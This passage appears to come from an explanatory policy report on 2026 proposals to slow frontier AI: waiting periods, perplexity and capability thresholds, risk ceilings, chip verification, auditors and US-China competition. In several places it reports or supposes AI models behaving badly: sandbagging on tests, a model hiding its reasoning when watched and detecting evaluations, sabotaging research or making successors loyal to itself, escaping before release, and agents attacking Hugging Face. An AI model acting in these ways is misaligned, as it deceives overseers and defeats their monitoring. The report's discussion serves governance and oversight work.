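OpenAI has also measured faster progress in 2026. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, mostly credits long-term investment in research and computing power, and automation to a lesser extent. He expects AI to help find better methods for pretraining, the main phase of training, as early as 2027. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) instead attributes the acceleration since the summer mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of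 AI. Amodei describes the whole industry and Pachocki describes OpenAI, so their accounts don't strictly contradict each other, but they suggest different rules. If compute drives most of the acceleration, a compute limit would slow it, while a waiting period would do little.

Faster research is also different from a runaway loop. Suppose a new model makes research 10% faster, the resulting discoveries add another r × 10%, the next ones add r² × 10%, and so on. If r is one half, the gains shrink each round and total about 20%. If r is above 1, each gain is larger than the last, and progress keeps accelerating without any more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues (2026) found that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, which here would mean that r is still below 1. Research can be twice as fast as it would be without AI while r remains below 1.

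AI's ability to choose good research questions is the hardest part to assess. Anthropic gave its models an open problem in AI safety and had them propose and test their own hypotheses. The models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers managed 23% in a similar five to seven days, according to Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement*. A single project with two human participants is thin evidence about research in general. Fist and colleagues accept that AI research is quickly becoming automated, but are less sure how much this will speed up progress in capabilities.

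### Amodei's waiting period

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a rule that paces development more generally. The speed limit is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which no developer could use a new frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially. Amodei compares the speed limit to the control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running out of control.

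The wait would give people time to study a model before it helps build the next one. Amodei thinks studying models to prevent later dangers would have been pointless in 2023, when they were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. He considers current models an excellent source of evidence about what can go wrong, and believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He also thinks time is short. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

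Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait on its own. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Work on safety, alignment and security is exempt. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says the company may lengthen it.

Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei denies that a security incident caused the delay and says it will last longer if the company isn't satisfied by January. Global News reports that the extra time helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that dozens of technical employees have moved to safety and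 security work and that more than 100 others will follow. Anthropic has separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

### How much time the waits add

Häggström estimates how much total delay the 14-day waits would add. He assumes that AI will pass through six more generations before Anthropic can no longer stop it, and that nobody makes any progress during the waits. The total delay would then be 6 × 14 = 84 days. On the same assumptions, waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540 days.

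These totals are upper bounds, because researchers keep working during each wait with the help of older models. If the new model makes research x times as fast as the previous one did, a wait of W days delays the next generation by only

W × (1 − 1/x)

days, provided the researchers don't finish that generation during the wait. The table applies this to six generations.

| Waiting period | Delay if all work stops | Delay if each new model doubles the speed of research | Delay if each new model raises it by a quarter |
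|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 42 days | 17 days |
| 60 days | 360 days | 180 days | 72 days |
| 90 days | 540 days | 270 days | 108 days |

METR's figure of nearly two compares research done with AI to research done without it. A single new generation of AI probably contributes less than that today, so the last column may be more accurate. A company that would have tested a new model for two weeks anyway before using it would lose no time under the 14-day rule.

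Amodei's goal was to gain an extra year or two. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would reach the lower end of that range only if all work stopped during each wait. If work continued with the help of older models, the agency would have to make each wait several times longer, or other rules would have to provide most of the extra time.

A waiting period does little to slow development at its present speed, but it would cap the number of model generations per year if the loop sped up greatly. If each model can be built only with the help of the one before it, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 90-day wait four. A company that could otherwise produce a successor in one week would need three weeks under the 14-day rule. However, the wait doesn't limit how much stronger each generation is, and a single large step could be dangerous.

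### A nine-month lag

The AI Futures Project proposes a lag that would keep each model out of AI research for nine months after training. This is three to four and a half times as long as Amodei's wait and about 20 times as long as Anthropic's. If all work stopped during each lag, six generations would take an extra four and a half years. In practice, developers would keep working with older models. If a new generation appeared every three months, the best model they could use would be three generations behind the newest.

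With such a long lag, the public would probably get a new model before the developer's own researchers could use it. Outsiders could then find its faults, and governments could respond to its abilities, before it influenced the design of a successor. The lag would also delay when a model could sabotage AI research or secretly make the next model loyal to itself.

Another attraction is that the rule has little effect if its supporters are wrong about recursive self-improvement. Using old models loses little time if new ones hardly speed up research, but causes a long delay if new ones speed it up enormously, which is when progress would otherwise have been fastest. Unlike minimum compute shares, a lag also adds more of its delay at high levels of capability, though in Gan's simulation this raised total risk when safety research achieved nothing.

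The main difficulty is that auditors would have to judge whether a model's work counts as AI research. The AI Futures Project would prefer to exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, as Anthropic does, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to evade. Safety researchers would then lose access to the best tools for nine months. If the exemptions stayed, auditors would have to separate safety work from capability work, as they would under minimum compute shares. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that under the 14-day rule Anthropic makes this distinction itself.

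### Thresholds instead of compute caps

Waiting periods end on a fixed date, whether or not the model is safe by then. Amodei's fifth principle would instead make progress depend on safeguards. InfoCom explains that an authority could block the training or use of a model if its capabilities exceeded set thresholds and safety and security had not improved to match. Public agencies or licensed private testers would test the models. The risk assessments would also cover training and use inside the company, because a model can do AI research, or escape, before it is released.

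In June 2026, Anthropic published a framework for regulating advanced AI that initially relies partly on compute. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic wants regulators to review these criteria at least once a year and eventually replace the compute figure with a measure of capability, mainly because the compute needed for a dangerous model will probably fall. A compute cap has to keep shrinking for the same reason. A threshold for hacking skill stays at the same level of danger however little compute it takes to reach, at least if defences don't change.

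The framework names four areas for testing: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. A government agency could block or withdraw a model that fails. Amodei compares this to aviation, where an aircraft must pass technical inspections before it carries passengers.

But an AI model, unlike an aircraft inspected on the ground, may already be dangerous during the tests. A capability test also has to wait until the model has been trained, so to stop training before the model reaches a threshold, a regulator has to predict its abilities from smaller models or from measurements during the run.

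### Perplexity as a common measure

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki proposed a measure that developers can take during training. Language models predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and perplexity measures how well they do this. An evaluator gives the model a text that it hasn't seen and records the probability p that it assigned to each token that actually came next. For N tokens, the log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, is

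L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

and the perplexity is e^L. If a model gives two successive tokens probabilities of 50% and 12.5%, its perplexity is 4, as though it had chosen between four equally likely tokens each time. A better model has a lower perplexity.

The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) lists OpenAI's published figures. The last two columns are based on the assumption that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as in the formula.

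| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Model that began to solve open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further major new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% to 51% |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit based on perplexity and other measurements, and to promise not to cross it until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example of such a milestone is a successor to the tools that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Those tools are already becoming less reliable. According to Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, GPT-6 Astra wrote out much less of its reasoning when testers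 told it that someone was reading it. In about half of the safety tests, the model could also tell that it was being tested.

The Business Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date. The range of 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation, and Pachocki did not propose it as the ceiling.

Perplexity is hard to manipulate, according to Qubit's *Az OpenAI közös felső határt szabna a mesterséges intelligencia fejlettségének* (2026). Companies can train a model on tasks that resemble a well-known test to make it look more capable than it is, but the article says this doesn't work for perplexity. Under a ceiling, however, a developer would want its model to look weaker. It could stop pretraining just before the limit and improve the model by other means, such as teaching it to reason for longer.

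A log-perplexity limit set slightly below GPT-4's score would have allowed most of the progress OpenAI made between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that the two models scored about the same, although OpenAI released GPT-5.2 almost three years later. Nearly all the progress in between came from reasoning and other training after pretraining. Perplexity began to fall substantially again only with GPT-5.3.

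The scores are also hard to compare, because developers split text into tokens in different ways and test their models on different texts. OpenAI measured its models on a small, fixed sample of its internal code, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement. Companies could solve part of this problem by agreeing on a secret common text and measuring the loss per character instead of per token. Deciding where to set the limit would be harder, because nobody knows which abilities appear at which score. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development, remarked that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at any of the scores OpenAI published.

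Perplexity still has an advantage over counting operations because it reflects efficiency gains made in pretraining. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, considered it much better than compute alone because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Pachocki acknowledges most of perplexity's weaknesses and proposes combining it with other measures.

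### OpenAI's limit relative to people

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's second essay. They propose that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, measured partly by perplexity. At the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor its models.

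Altman and Brockman want a limit on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. Other threshold proposals, by contrast, let development continue once a developer has shown that its system is safe. Altman and Brockman's limit could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. They write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up control of the future to it.

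Perplexity is poorly suited to this second limit, since a model's score on a sample of code doesn't show how much smarter it is than a person. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the post also doesn't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. In Amodei's plan, the law would settle both questions. OpenAI relies on standards that developers agree among themselves. It complains that it already makes costly safety decisions without knowing whether others follow comparable standards, and an agreement without outside checks wouldn't change that.

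### A ceiling on monthly risk

The AI Futures Project cares about the pace of development only as a proxy for the risk of catastrophe, so its ideal rule is a ceiling on that risk, such as 1% per month for each company. The government would appoint several outside assessors with the same access as employees. Each assessor would estimate the risk from the company's plans over a coming period, and the government would compare a weighted average of the estimates with the ceiling. The assessors have to estimate the risk in advance because nobody could learn from a catastrophe that had already ended human control.

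The risk ceiling would reward safety measures that a speed limit would not. A company might choose a design that is ten times less efficient but easier to monitor, because this would lower its assessed risk and let it continue. A company that caught a model trying to make its successor loyal to AI instead of people would have to withdraw that model, whereas under a speed limit it could keep using the model.

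The figure of 1% comes from the illustrative scenario that Gan's model borrowed, in which regulation lowers the total risk from 75% to about 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. The scenario's 18 months run from the automation of all programming to AI that beats the best human experts at almost every mental task. If three companies each create a 1% risk per month for 18 months, the total is

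1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) ≈ 42%

so the figure fits if the period still lasts 18 months. But if the rule slows development by a year, as the AI Futures Project thinks American rules might, the same ceiling allows a total risk of 60%. To keep the total at 40% over 30 months, the ceiling would have to be about 0.57% per month. The AI Futures Project would allow more than 1% late in the period if the early months turn out safer.

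The paper that proposes the ceiling of 1% per month calls it enormously high. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Spread evenly, 1% per month is about one in 73,000 per hour, which is nearly 14,000 times as high, and the harm would be far greater. The paper still says that companies would probably not find it easy to stay below the ceiling, because one training run might produce a model much more capable than anyone expected.

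Another dispute is whether anyone can estimate such a risk. METR's existing assessment of AI companies gives no numerical risk estimates. It would also take a long time to learn from experience whether assessors were right, because a company with a true risk of 1% per month has an 89% chance of getting through a year without a catastrophe, and one with a risk of 5% per month still has a 54% chance. The choice of assessors could also determine the result. If two assessors put the risk at 0.1% and a third puts it at 5%, the mean is 1.7% and the company must slow down. If an assessor who estimates 1% replaces the third, the mean is 0.4% and the company may speed up.

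Two of the AI Futures Project's own researchers, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, reject regulating models case by case because scientists can't reliably determine how dangerous a model will become. They fear that companies would continue as dangerously as before, "but now with a stamp of approval". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that they made this argument against Amodei's plan, but it applies equally to the risk ceiling. In its original proposal, the AI Futures Project conceded that companies would pressure the assessors and that a badly run system could displace rules that are harder to manipulate.

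### Too little, too much or self-serving

Many critics want to stop development. Häggström compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had taken Amodei's September essay as a proposal to slow from 90 km/h to 50, but after seeing the 14-day figure he thinks 85 is more accurate. He also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait without a guarantee that its rivals will do the same. In his view, a company on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay doing so.

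Amodei opposes a pause for three reasons: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. Such a pause would remove the first reason, so his answer would show how much weight he puts on the other two. thezvi also doubts that mandatory risk reports and tests would restrain a company that wanted to evade their purpose.

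In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. Like Altman and Brockman, Sanders and Casar would limit AI relative to people, but the bill's limit would never rise. Under a ban, officials would not have to estimate the risk of each model, but they would still have to decide when an AI system counts as superintelligent. President Trump opposes broad restrictions on AI development.

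Critics consider such restraint unnecessary or harmful. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, called Amodei's plan a very dangerous idea, according to Freedom Bunker. He objects that it gives officials great unchecked power and that established companies would write the rules to keep out competitors. Google has not slowed down, with four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei considers his company's six-week delay very substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

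Others suspect that Anthropic benefits from looking cautious. The second essay appeared 11 days after the company's shares began trading. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic's share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in October, as a risk to investors, and that the company released two new models in November. Still, the delay was probably real, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal penalties.

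Charlie Bullock of the policy organisation LawAI agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but distrusts Anthropic's lobbying. He says the only federal bill the company has supported would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block dangerous models only if they posed imminent catastrophic harm. He suggests drafting the strong bill that Amodei's essay describes and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it would support that bill.

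## Measuring compliance and preventing abuse

Even a strong bill would achieve little if officials couldn't tell whether companies were obeying it. Chips are the easiest thing to check, because they are physical objects and few factories make them. It is harder to find out how much the chips compute, and whether companies are using them to train models or to serve customers. Judging what a research project is for is harder still, and measuring what a model can do is the hardest.

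| Kind of rule | What an enforcer needs to see | Main ways to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on installed compute | Every chip that leaves a factory, and where it is now | Factory inspections, chip registry, location checks |
| Cap or growth limit on training compute | The operations behind each model, across all sites | Cloud records, power meters, counters in chips |
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | What each part of a company's compute is doing | Auditors inside the company, published research |
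| Waiting period | Which model did which research, and when its training ended | Auditors who read the models' activity logs |
| Capability threshold | Test results for unreleased models | Outside evaluators, secret tests |
| Risk ceiling | All of the above, plus the company's plans and safeguards | Several assessors with the access of employees |
| Reversibility requirement | Where all chips and copies of a model are, and how long a shutdown takes | Chip registry, shutdown drills, metered chips |

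### Chips and operations

Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore register nearly every new chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 enforcement tools by how close they are to use. The table shows some of these ratings, which are one computer scientist's judgement of published research.

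| Maturity | Tools |
|---|---|
| Ready now | Cloud companies' billing records; power meters; inspections of data centres; export controls |
| Needs engineering | Chip registries; software that locates chips by timing their replies; identity checks on cloud customers |
| Needs research and development | Tamper-resistant counters in chips; cryptographic proof of what happened in a training run; off-switches in chips |
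| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several parties sign; chips that exchange data quickly only within a small group |

Locating chips should be cheap. Ansari cites an estimate that a system of several dozen servers, which would locate chips by timing their replies, would cost less than $1 million over several years. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the tracking rules in the Chip Security Act, a proposed American law, "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the rules, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this.

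On 30 November Nvidia announced that some cloud companies outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which estimates a chip's location partly from communication delays. World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* explains that the software runs on the customer's servers and can't switch a chip off. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* puts the software's coverage at more than 100,000 chips. Even at the equivalent of 2.5 H100s each, 100,000 chips would make up less than 2% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025.

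The Chip Security Act would go further. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December to include it in the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. The Act would help officials find chips but not disable them. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require every advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting.

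A registry shows who has chips but not how much computing the chips do. Cloud companies already record this because they charge by the chip-hour. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which a developer would notify its government before a large training run, and the cloud company would check the notification before providing the chips. A developer could evade this by dividing the work among several cloud companies. Ansari gives the example of BLOOM, a language model trained with 5.8 × 10^23 operations, which its developers could in theory have disguised as 58 separate jobs of 10^22. The MIRI draft requires no approval up to that level. Cloud companies would have to pool their records to detect the split, and they have no records of chips that a developer owns.

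Power meters cover those chips too, but they can't distinguish AI from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often the meters would raise a false alarm.

Counters inside the chips would be more precise. Nvidia's H100 already has some, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and an owner might alter them through the chip's firmware. One proposal would scatter 10,000 small security circuits across each chip. With 40,000 transistors each, they would take up half a percent of an H100. Nobody has built such a chip, and Ansari doubts that circuits this small could resist an attacker who has the chip in a laboratory.

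Chipmakers would need an estimated 18 months to four years to develop secure counters, and enough of the new chips would take another four years to spread. If work began at the end of 2026, the whole process would finish between 2032 and 2034. Ansari expects governments to lose some of their leverage over chipmakers between about 2032 and 2036, as more countries learn to make advanced chips. Experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board disagree even more widely about whether such hardware could settle disputes between states. Optimists expect mass production within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists consider it impossible.

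### Training or serving customers

A company that must use 70% of its compute for customers has a reason to disguise training as work for customers. The two usually produce different patterns of data traffic. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that a cluster serving customers constantly exchanges data with the internet, while one training a model mostly reads data stored on site. Software that analyzes such signals has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, according to Ansari, but nobody has systematically tested it against developers who try to fool it.

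Even if nobody cheats, software that identifies large training runs with 95% accuracy can produce mostly false alarms when such runs are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 computing jobs are large training runs and that the software is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job. It then flags 95 of the training runs and 495 other jobs, so about five out of six alarms are false. These alarms are reliable enough for choosing which sites to inspect, but not for imposing a fine.

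Training a model is also becoming more like running it for customers. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt many tasks and trains it on the graded results, so much of the work is running the model, as it would for a customer. To tell the two apart, auditors would have to check who sent the requests and where the answers went, which they could do without reading customers' messages themselves. The AI Futures Project suggests using AI auditors, because a company can shut one down and erase its memory after it has reported its findings.

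### Publishing research instead of classifying it

A company's researchers know better than any auditor whether a project is likely to make models safer or just more capable. The AI Futures Project's duty to publish safety research means auditors don't have to judge this.

Suppose a company counts an experiment towards its safety share. The experiment costs $10 million and finds a way to train models more cheaply, which would be worth $30 million to the company if it stayed secret. If competitors can read about it at once, the company has paid $10 million for little or no advantage over them. It would do better to use that compute for real safety research, which it has to pay for anyway.

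Some exceptions would be necessary. Companies could withhold code that revealed a model's design, and researchers could ask outside auditors for further redactions. The auditors would see the complete records and make sure companies published any progress in capability.

The duty to publish weakens the incentive to disguise capability research but doesn't remove it. A company with far more compute than its competitors may gain the most from a published training method, because it can use the method on a larger scale. Publication also speeds up the rest of the industry, including foreign companies that the rule doesn't cover. Some safety research is dangerous to publish, such as studies of how to make a model ignore its safeguards. Auditors would still have to judge the purpose of any research that companies are allowed to keep secret.

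As an alternative, the AI Futures Project suggests that auditors estimate how much a company's safety research would also improve its models and adjust the required share accordingly. This keeps the research secret but brings back the difficult judgement.

### How companies could game a capability index

If a high score on the Epoch Capabilities Index triggered restrictions, companies would want their models to look weaker, just as they would under a perplexity limit.

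A company could train its model to do badly on tests of AI research, which is known as sandbagging. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this. They could train the model further on research tasks, and a jump in its score would suggest that it already had the ability. They could also search the company's records for training meant to lower the score. Some models can tell when someone is testing them, so a model might also underperform without its developer's knowledge.

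A company that stayed under a limit by choosing what its model was good at would be harder to object to. Suppose a regulator averages a model's scores in mathematics and software engineering and caps the average at 165. A model with 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering averages 167, which is too high. If the developer let the mathematics score fall to 160, it could raise the software score to 170 and comply. At 14 points a year, that six-point gain would be about five months of progress in the skill that matters more for automating AI research. The regulator could prevent this with a separate ceiling for each dangerous skill, but a developer could then divide the skills among several models that work together.

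Secret tests would be harder to game, but they may not stay secret if the company runs them on its own computers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a feature of recent chips, confidential computing, that could help. The regulator supplies the questions and the company supplies the model, and each learns only the final score. According to Ansari, this doesn't yet work for computations spread over several chips, so it is unsuitable for the largest models.

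### Auditors and whistleblowers

The AI Futures Project thinks auditors with the same access as employees would be enough to enforce American rules if the government backs them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators who see only the finished model miss risks that arise earlier, as in the attack on Hugging Face. That example supports the argument because the models involved were unreleased, though Apollo Research has a financial interest in the conclusion because it does this kind of work.

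Companies have begun to admit evaluators voluntarily. Anthropic announced on 15 October (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026) that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. OpenAI signed narrower agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026) welcomes OpenAI's agreements but considers them weaker than the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised.

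Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. METR will at first examine only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. These terms may suit a study of one model's behaviour, but an auditor who sees a single run can't verify a limit on all of a company's research.

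Auditors' financial ties to developers are another weakness. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and the two already run a joint business group, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a company they do other significant business with. A government could instead collect a fee from all developers and assign the auditors itself.

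Whistleblowers can reveal what a company hides from its auditors, such as a second set of records, but they need protection. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. A law could prevent such disputes by stating what employees may tell an official auditor, whatever their contracts say.

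### How officials and companies could misuse the rules

An official who can halt a company's research can use that power to demand favours. Heim and colleagues, who support using compute to govern AI, warn that such powers could infringe civil liberties, protect powerful companies and entrench authoritarian regimes. Their post summarises a report by 19 people, several of them from OpenAI, and they advise readers to be wary of possible bias towards developers.

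Favouritism is easiest where officials rely on judgement. Under a risk ceiling, a government could punish a company it disliked by appointing pessimistic assessors, and nobody could prove that their estimates were biased. The AI Futures Project points out that a numerical compute rule applies to all leading companies alike. An official could still take a bribe to ignore a violation, but investigators could check the company's records against the limit.

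A uniform threshold can still favour some companies. If every developer had to use at least 70% of its compute for customers, an established developer already at 65% could easily comply, but a new laboratory with no product would have to find buyers for most of its compute before it could train anything. An absolute ceiling on research compute has the opposite effect, because it restricts the largest companies first and lets smaller ones catch up.

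Large companies can also influence the rules directly. Senator Jim Banks accuses Nvidia of spending $5 million to lobby against his earlier chip bill, which Congress dropped from the 2025 defence package. If Foster's account is right, lawmakers heard publicly that chip tracking might be infeasible while the leading manufacturer believed it was feasible. Regulators with their own engineers would depend less on what the industry tells them.

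The danger of surveillance depends on how many people the rules cover. Heim and colleagues would exempt small-scale computing and check the identity only of those who directly buy large amounts of cloud compute. This would hardly affect ordinary users. But such narrow rules could miss a specialised model with dangerous abilities if it took as little compute to train as AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and needed less than 10^23 operations.

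A power to switch off chips remotely raises the greatest concern, since whoever holds it could paralyse a rival's economy. Some designers would therefore share it among governments, but the protection this gives depends on how many must sign. If five governments hold keys and a chip needs three signatures to renew its permission to run, no single government can stop the chip, but any three can by refusing to sign. If renewal takes all five signatures, any one government can stop it. Requiring all five makes more sense for permission to start a dangerous training run, because a government that abused its veto could block new runs but couldn't shut down existing services.

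### Appeals, expiry dates and the trade-off with risk

Heim and colleagues recommend public reports, internal inspectors, regular reviews and a right to go to court. A court can easily decide whether a company exceeded 10^25 operations, but it would struggle to decide whether the company's monthly risk was 0.8% or 1.2%, and would probably defer to the assessors. Appeals also have to be fast, because a company that wins its case after six months may already have lost its lead.

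Officials must win a new vote to keep their powers past an expiry date. Companies also know from the date how long they have to wait, so a compute limit that expires needs a plan for lifting it gradually to avoid a compute overhang.

The rules that are hardest to abuse are also the least closely tied to risk. Suppose two companies use the same amount of compute, but one monitors its models closely and the other barely monitors its own. A compute limit would treat the two companies alike. A risk ceiling would slow only the careless one if the assessors were honest and competent, but dishonest or incompetent assessors could slow only the careful one instead.

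A government could set a numerical limit for everyone and let assessors adjust it within narrow bounds. For example, assessors might be allowed to halve a company's research compute for up to 90 days if they publish their reasons. These bounds would limit the damage a hostile government could do to a company. But halving the compute wouldn't contain a model that was already escaping its developer's control. Somebody would need the power to stop the company completely and immediately, before any court had heard the case.

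## Rival countries and international agreements

A government may be able to stop its own AI companies, but not those of a rival country. The most common objection to limits is therefore that if the United States slows down and China doesn't, China will eventually take the lead, and dangerous systems will be built anyway under a government that has accepted no restraint. Amodei gives a version of this objection as one of his reasons for opposing a pause.

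The objection assumes that Chinese companies would keep advancing at the same pace. The AI Futures Project expects them to slow down too, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and worse methods to steal.

### How a follower learns from the leader

Diffusion is the spread of knowledge from leader to follower. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, calls it "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind another rider. A Chinese company can distil an American model by training its own model on the American model's answers. It can also adopt methods that American companies have proven, or wait a few months and buy the same training data for much less. Spies can steal a model's weights, and researchers pick up ideas from blog posts and at parties in San Francisco.

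The wider the gap, the more there is to copy. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, therefore models the follower's progress as

follower's speed = own research + δ × gap

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Suppose the leader is 100 units ahead and advances by 16.7 units a month. The follower gains 3.4 units a month from its own research, and δ is 13.3%, so it keeps pace six months behind. If the leader stops, the follower still gains 16.7 units in the first month or so. But when the gap has shrunk to 50 units, its speed is down to 10, and near the end it has little besides its own research. If that research continues at a constant speed, closing the gap takes

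(1/δ) × ln(1 + δ × gap / own research) ≈ 12 months

which is twice the original lead.

### How far behind China is

In December 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese models were about 6 to 7 months behind the best American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies couldn't follow the United States.

The first figure rests mainly on Epoch AI's comparison of release dates. For the second, ChinaTalk relies on the Institute for Progress, which starts from the difference in compute. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. Past gains in capability from added compute suggest that this advantage alone should put the American companies about 13 months ahead. The institute then estimates, partly from experiments with DeepSeek's R1 model, that distillation offsets half of this lead,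 or 6.5 months. Adding 6.5 months to the observed gap gives 13 to 14 months.

The 13-month estimate is consistent with the growth rates given earlier. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold, and a company with one sixteenth of the compute is about 12 months behind. If algorithms instead improve tenfold a year, the company is only 8.5 months behind. The estimate is therefore sensitive to the rate of algorithmic improvement, which nobody knows well.

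ChinaTalk adds several caveats:

- American companies often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese companies seem to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's author would add about two months to the American lead, which the headline figures leave out.
- Distillation is only one form of drafting, so China may gain more than 6.5 months from following.
- American companies are trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around them.

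The safeguards mostly hide a model's reasoning. They work less well for programming because customers can see the code a model writes and the tools it uses, and a Chinese company can check the code by running it. Alibaba's campaign to collect Claude's answers involved 151 million exchanges and targeted software engineering and long tasks.

ChinaTalk concludes that slowing down is more compatible with an American lead than many people think. If American companies held each model for another six months before release, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might stay the same or widen. Unlike a release delay, limits on compute or automated research would slow the growth of capability inside American companies. ChinaTalk expects these limits to reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

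Stricter limits would shrink the American lead over China more. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, halving American research compute would leave an eightfold advantage, or a lead of about nine months, before accounting for any speedup China gets from following the leader. The minimum shares proposed by the AI Futures Project could cut American research compute to a tenth. That would leave a 1.6-fold advantage, or a lead of only about two months, if Chinese companies continued their research at full scale.

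### Domestic rules when the rival keeps racing

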